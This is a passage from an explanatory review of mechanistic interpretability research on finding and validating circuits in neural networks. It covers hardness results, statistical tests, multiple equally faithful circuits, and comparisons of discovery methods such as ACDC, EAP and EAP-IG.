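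Finding a small circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and many versions of the problem are also hard to approximate. For these versions, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in relative size. These results alone don't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

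These worst-case results show that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can succeed on every network. The networks on which an algorithm fails may be very different from trained ones, so the results don't show that finding a small circuit in GPT-2 small is hard, or that greedy search usually does badly. The smallest-hitting-set problem is NP-hard too, but modern solvers often handle it well, which is why Hadad and colleagues could use one. The results are also about circuits of neurons that match the network exactly, so they may not hold for circuits of transformer edges that only have to match it within a tolerance.

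Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because little is known about which networks are typical. They add that the problems may be hard in practice too, since heuristics have disagreed or found unfaithful circuits in experiments. But these failures could have other causes, such as scores that ignore interactions between components.

### Testing a circuit on a sample

Statistical tests give up certainty in exchange for scale. Shi, Beltran Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into hypothesis tests:

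- **Mechanism preservation:** the circuit performs as well as the full model.
- **Mechanism localization:** removing the circuit eliminates the model's ability to do the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no redundant edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits, two hard-coded into synthetic models and four that researchers had discovered in transformers. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed two of the three tests, and the docstring circuit passed the minimality test.

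A finite sample of prompts can bound how often a circuit fails to match the model. Suppose each comparison is pass-or-fail, and the circuit passes on all n prompts drawn independently from some distribution. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Passing on 300 prompts therefore gives 95% confidence that the circuit fails on less than about 1% of the distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the number of edges in the model or require a verifier.

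The guarantee covers only the distribution the prompts came from, and it allows rare failures. A sampled CIFAR-10 circuit might match the model on nearly every image in a region and still not be robust, because robustness requires a match on all of them.

The circuit also has to be fixed before anyone draws the test prompts. If a search picks the circuit for doing well on those same prompts, the calculation has to cover every circuit the search might have returned. About 10^788 circuits contain 1% of GPT-2 small's edges, and a simple bound that sums the chance of error over all of them raises the requirement from 300 prompts to about 182,000. Testing the chosen circuit on fresh prompts keeps the requirement at 300.

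A hypothesis test can give an even weaker guarantee if its null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property. Passing then means only that the sample didn't provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. Passing is easier with a small sample, and with a very large one the test can reject a circuit over a difference too small to matter.

The three properties can also conflict. In the OR network, a circuit with either edge alone satisfies preservation and minimality but fails localization, while a circuit with both edges satisfies preservation and localization but fails minimality. No circuit in that network has all three properties, so a real circuit may fail a test because the model has redundancy rather than because the circuit is wrong.

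## Different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

A circuit that matches the model on every prompt may be one of many that do. These circuits can contain very different edges, and their faithfulness gives no reason to prefer one over another. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine a single value for it. The usual tests often do not identify a single circuit in this sense.

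### Two paths into one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so the model computes X by two separate paths. A circuit is any set of these nodes, and nodes outside it are fixed at 0.

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A,B} all output X, so they have zero error. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability p. Choosing the smallest of the three faithful circuits rules out {A,B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B turns one of these circuits into the other without changing the model, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must give both circuits the same score.

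The tie breaks if the circuit must also predict what happens when someone sets a node by hand. Setting a node outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output, because that node stays fixed at 0. The outputs are then:

| Intervention | Model | {A} | {B} | {A,B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
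| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

When X is 0, {B} gives the wrong output if A is set to 1, and {A} gives the wrong output if B is set to 1. This rules out both circuits, and only {A,B} matches the model in every row. Setting nodes to 0 rules out the same two circuits, and amounts to the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small.

Adding interventions can rule out circuits but never adds new exact matches, because a circuit that matches the model exactly on the longer list of interventions also matches it on the shorter one. It is hard to know which interventions to add. Suppose five nodes copy X, and the output is 1 when at least three of them are 1. Without interventions, any circuit of three or more nodes is faithful, which gives 16 circuits. Setting one node at a time leaves six of these, the full circuit and the five circuits that lack one node. Singling out the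 full circuit requires setting more than one node at a time, for example two nodes to 0.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

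They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped in values from other inputs and checked that the network and the algorithm responded the same way. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

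The counts probably exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one edge that never changes an answer. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any of these can be attached to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many valid circuits, though these differ only near the output.

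### Searching for dissimilar circuits

GPT-2 small has far too many circuits to enumerate, but a search can look for circuits that differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues learned a mask for one circuit, then learned another with a penalty for reusing its edges. If R is the set of edges already found, E is the set of all edges, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability of keeping edge e, the penalty is

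(1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e).

They added this to the terms for accuracy, sparsity and completeness.

On the indirect-object task, one pair of circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), yet both had 100% accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. It is very small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, the index ranged from 0.051 to 0.110, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

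Accuracy is a weak test of faithfulness. A circuit passes if, with all excluded edges set to zero, it makes the right name more likely than the other name, however much the rest of its output differs from the model's. Many circuits can pass this test even when the effects of edges simply add. If ten edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference and a right answer requires 0.5, any five of them are enough. There are 252 such five-edge circuits, and each can be paired with another that shares none of its edges.

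Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is a more general version of this. They assume the network is locally linear, so each edge contributes separately to the output. There are so many sets of edges that some very different ones must have nearly the same total contribution. If the model's decision has some margin, nearly equal totals produce the same answer. Low overlap between circuits can therefore come from choosing different parts of one widely distributed mechanism.

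The deletion results also make it doubtful that the two indirect-object circuits are independent. Deleting either one lowered the model's accuracy to about 46%. In the two-path network, one path still works after the other is deleted. But deleting the first indirect-object circuit made the model fail, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or edges outside both circuits push the output the wrong way. This experiment doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several mechanisms are active at the same time in normal operation.

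Some of these circuits may do the task in a way the full model doesn't. Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit with three edges from those they found in repeated runs. It connects the embeddings to the first MLP block, that block to the value input of L10H7, and L10H7 to the output. This circuit is right 86.7% of the time, although L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the right answer's logit in the full model. A likely explanation is that the head attends equally to all positions because its query and key inputs are zero, so it suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead.

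Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Scoring edges by removing them one at a time would therefore miss all three.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary. Without it, they found an accurate circuit for each of the two sentence templates, but found none for the whole task. However, the correct name always comes first in one template and second in the other, so a circuit for a single template could succeed by copying the name at a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated.

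They also ran the search 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges on average, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the overlap penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. But a small intersection doesn't rule out a common core, because an edge that each run has a 90% chance of finding has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

A useful check would be to run the same mask search on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability methods in general. If the search also finds accurate circuits there, accuracy is poor evidence of a learned mechanism. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

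### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets the variation between circuits differently. In its main task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and must then produce the target. The study varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Running ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

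Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. If this difference reflected specialised mechanisms, edges that appeared in only one band's circuits should mainly help with words from that band. To test this, the study added such edges to a core of edges common to all five conditions. The accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

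The core also shows why strict intersections can mislead. In the largest model, edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. Results for transfer between bands and for the majority core were similar on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

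The circuits agree more closely on the roles of attention heads than on individual edges. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head were in the strict core. Evaluating circuits by component hides much of the remaining variation. Keeping every outgoing edge of each core component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

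As a control, the study trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. The circuits for these two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect when a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

Transfer is less informative about two mechanisms that work on the same prompts. In the two-path network, {A} and {B} both succeed on every input, so each would transfer perfectly. The study also swapped models' internal states between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in later layers, usually near the end of the model, where the state may already contain the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that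 showing redundancy in the model itself would require removing several circuits.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that differed from each other, required them only to give the right answers, and set the excluded edges to zero. The Pythia study used corrupted prompts instead of zeros, and its goal was to match the model's whole output distribution. That goal, which Edge Pruning shares, probably allows fewer unrelated circuits.

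### When the more faithful circuit is worse

If a search returns several circuits, the obvious choice is the most faithful one. Geng and colleagues tested how often this choice is wrong. They ran each discovery method with 30 seeds, made the circuits for each task equal in size, and evaluated every circuit in two ways:

- **Faithfulness:** the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts.
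- **Behaviour:** the share of answers that matched the full model's on 100 new prompts. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year.

The table covers four language-model tasks. In both evaluations, the excluded edges carried values from other prompts. A pair is misranked if the worse circuit, the one with the lower behaviour score, has the better KL. Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing, learns a mask over edges.

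| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour score when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Most of these losses are small. One percentage point is one test prompt, so some of the misrankings are probably due to chance. The misranking rates also don't show which method finds better circuits, because it is easier to put two circuits in the wrong order when all of them are nearly equally good. On the indirect-object task, EAP-IG circuits matched 98% of the model's answers on average, compared with 90% for EAP circuits.

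The values used to replace the excluded edges can cause much larger errors. Geng and colleagues also made variants of hand-built circuits by swapping some components for others. On the greater-than task, KL divergence with the excluded edges set to zero misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Their explanation is that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test it, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own signals on some of the excluded edges. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both validation and new prompts. This shows that the replacement signals can determine the ranking. But the search could try up to 50 sets per pair, and a search that long might also reverse many correct rankings.

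Geng and colleagues caution that they measure behaviour rather than mechanism. A circuit with a perfect behaviour score could still compute its answers differently from the model.

### Necessity and specificity

Completeness tests remove a circuit from the full model and look for a drop in performance. But removing any large set of components is likely to do some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of components of each type:

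necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

They also measure specificity by comparing how much accuracy on a task falls when they remove that task's circuit with how much it falls when they remove the circuits of other tasks. The difference should be large if the circuit is specific to its task.

Li and Subramani tested five models on six tasks, including addition, identifying indirect objects and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the top-scoring 10% of units, then built the task's circuit from the units selected on at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the share of a prompt's selected units that are in the task's circuit.

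| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

On most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set of these components. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, so necessity alone doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

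The scoring method affected which heads and MLP blocks were in a circuit more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56.

The main experiments removed components by setting their outputs to zero, which also disrupts general-purpose processing. Replacing the outputs with their averages led to the same conclusions. Replacing them with values from a matched corrupted prompt would leave more of this processing intact, so circuits tested that way might be more specific.

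### Reporting several circuits or testing more interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every circuit that fits when the evidence can't decide between them. For the two-path network without interventions, one would report that either path is enough. Edge frequencies lose this information. If repeated searches return A half the time and B half the time, the frequencies alone don't show that every faithful circuit needs A or B.

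If each run selects one of three interchangeable paths, each path would appear in about a third of the runs, and majority voting would discard them all. This doesn't seem to have been a major problem for the Pythia circuits, where voting across repeated runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

The union of the circuits keeps all the redundant paths, but it can be large. The 20 indirect-object circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty together contain 7,382 different edges, or 23% of the graph. Adding edges can also make a circuit less faithful, so the union needs its own evaluation.

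The other response is to require the circuit to match the model under more interventions. In the two-path network, the only circuit that did so was the whole network. In a language model, most edges probably have at least a small effect under some intervention, so an exact match could require nearly all of them. Allowing some error makes smaller circuits possible but can bring back ties. When matches must be exact, a new intervention can only remove candidates, but if every circuit has some error, it can change which one has the lowest average error. Testing with interventions also doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, since all 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had passed an intervention test.

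How much it matters that different circuits reproduce the same behaviour depends on the purpose of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for prediction or control. One faithful circuit is enough to show that a small set of edges can produce the behaviour under the chosen replacement values. But predicting what happens when a component fails requires knowing which other components can take over its role.

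Repeated searches can suggest alternative paths, and removing those paths separately and together can show whether they substitute for each other. In a network with two paths, A and B, this takes three tests: removing A, removing B and removing both.
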